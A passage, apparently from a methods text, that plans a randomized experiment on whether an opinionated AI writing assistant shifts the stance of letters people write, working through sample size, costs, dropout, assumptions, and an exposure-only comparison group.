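people, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the letters' stance. It was 0.58 in the social media experiment. Detecting a shift of 0.10 would therefore take about 530 people per group, or 1,590 in total. If prior opinions and the letters had a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for those opinions would reduce the total by 36%, to about 1,020. This adjustment is safe because the opinions came before the treatment. Finding out whether the lean affects supporters and opponents differently, by the 0.10 in the table, would take roughly four times as many people.

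Jakesch and colleagues paid $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes. Paying 1,590 writers at that rate would cost about $2,400. If one in five people failed to return after the first survey, the researchers would have to survey about 1,990 people, adding about $1,000 at 50 cents each. Labelling would add to the cost, since the letters alone would contain nearly 10,000 sentences if they were as long as the posts in the social media experiment. These people would drop out before random assignment, so the groups would remain comparable, but the results might not apply to people like those who left.

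The protocol still assumes that the early survey didn't change how people responded to the assistants, that the balanced assistant differed from Maria's only in its lean, and that raters made similar errors in every group. It also assumes that participants didn't influence one another, which is reasonable in an online experiment but less so in a town where people read each other's letters. Paid volunteers may check suggestions less carefully than people whose names will appear in the newspaper.

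Even with full logs, comparing the three groups wouldn't separate the effect of accepted text from the effect of exposure, because people would still choose which suggestions to accept. The researchers could add a fourth group that sees suggestions from Maria's assistant but can't insert them. Comparing this group with the control group would estimate the effect of exposure alone. The new group would require about 530 more writers, and some of them would probably retype the suggestions, so the researchers would have to check the logs for this.
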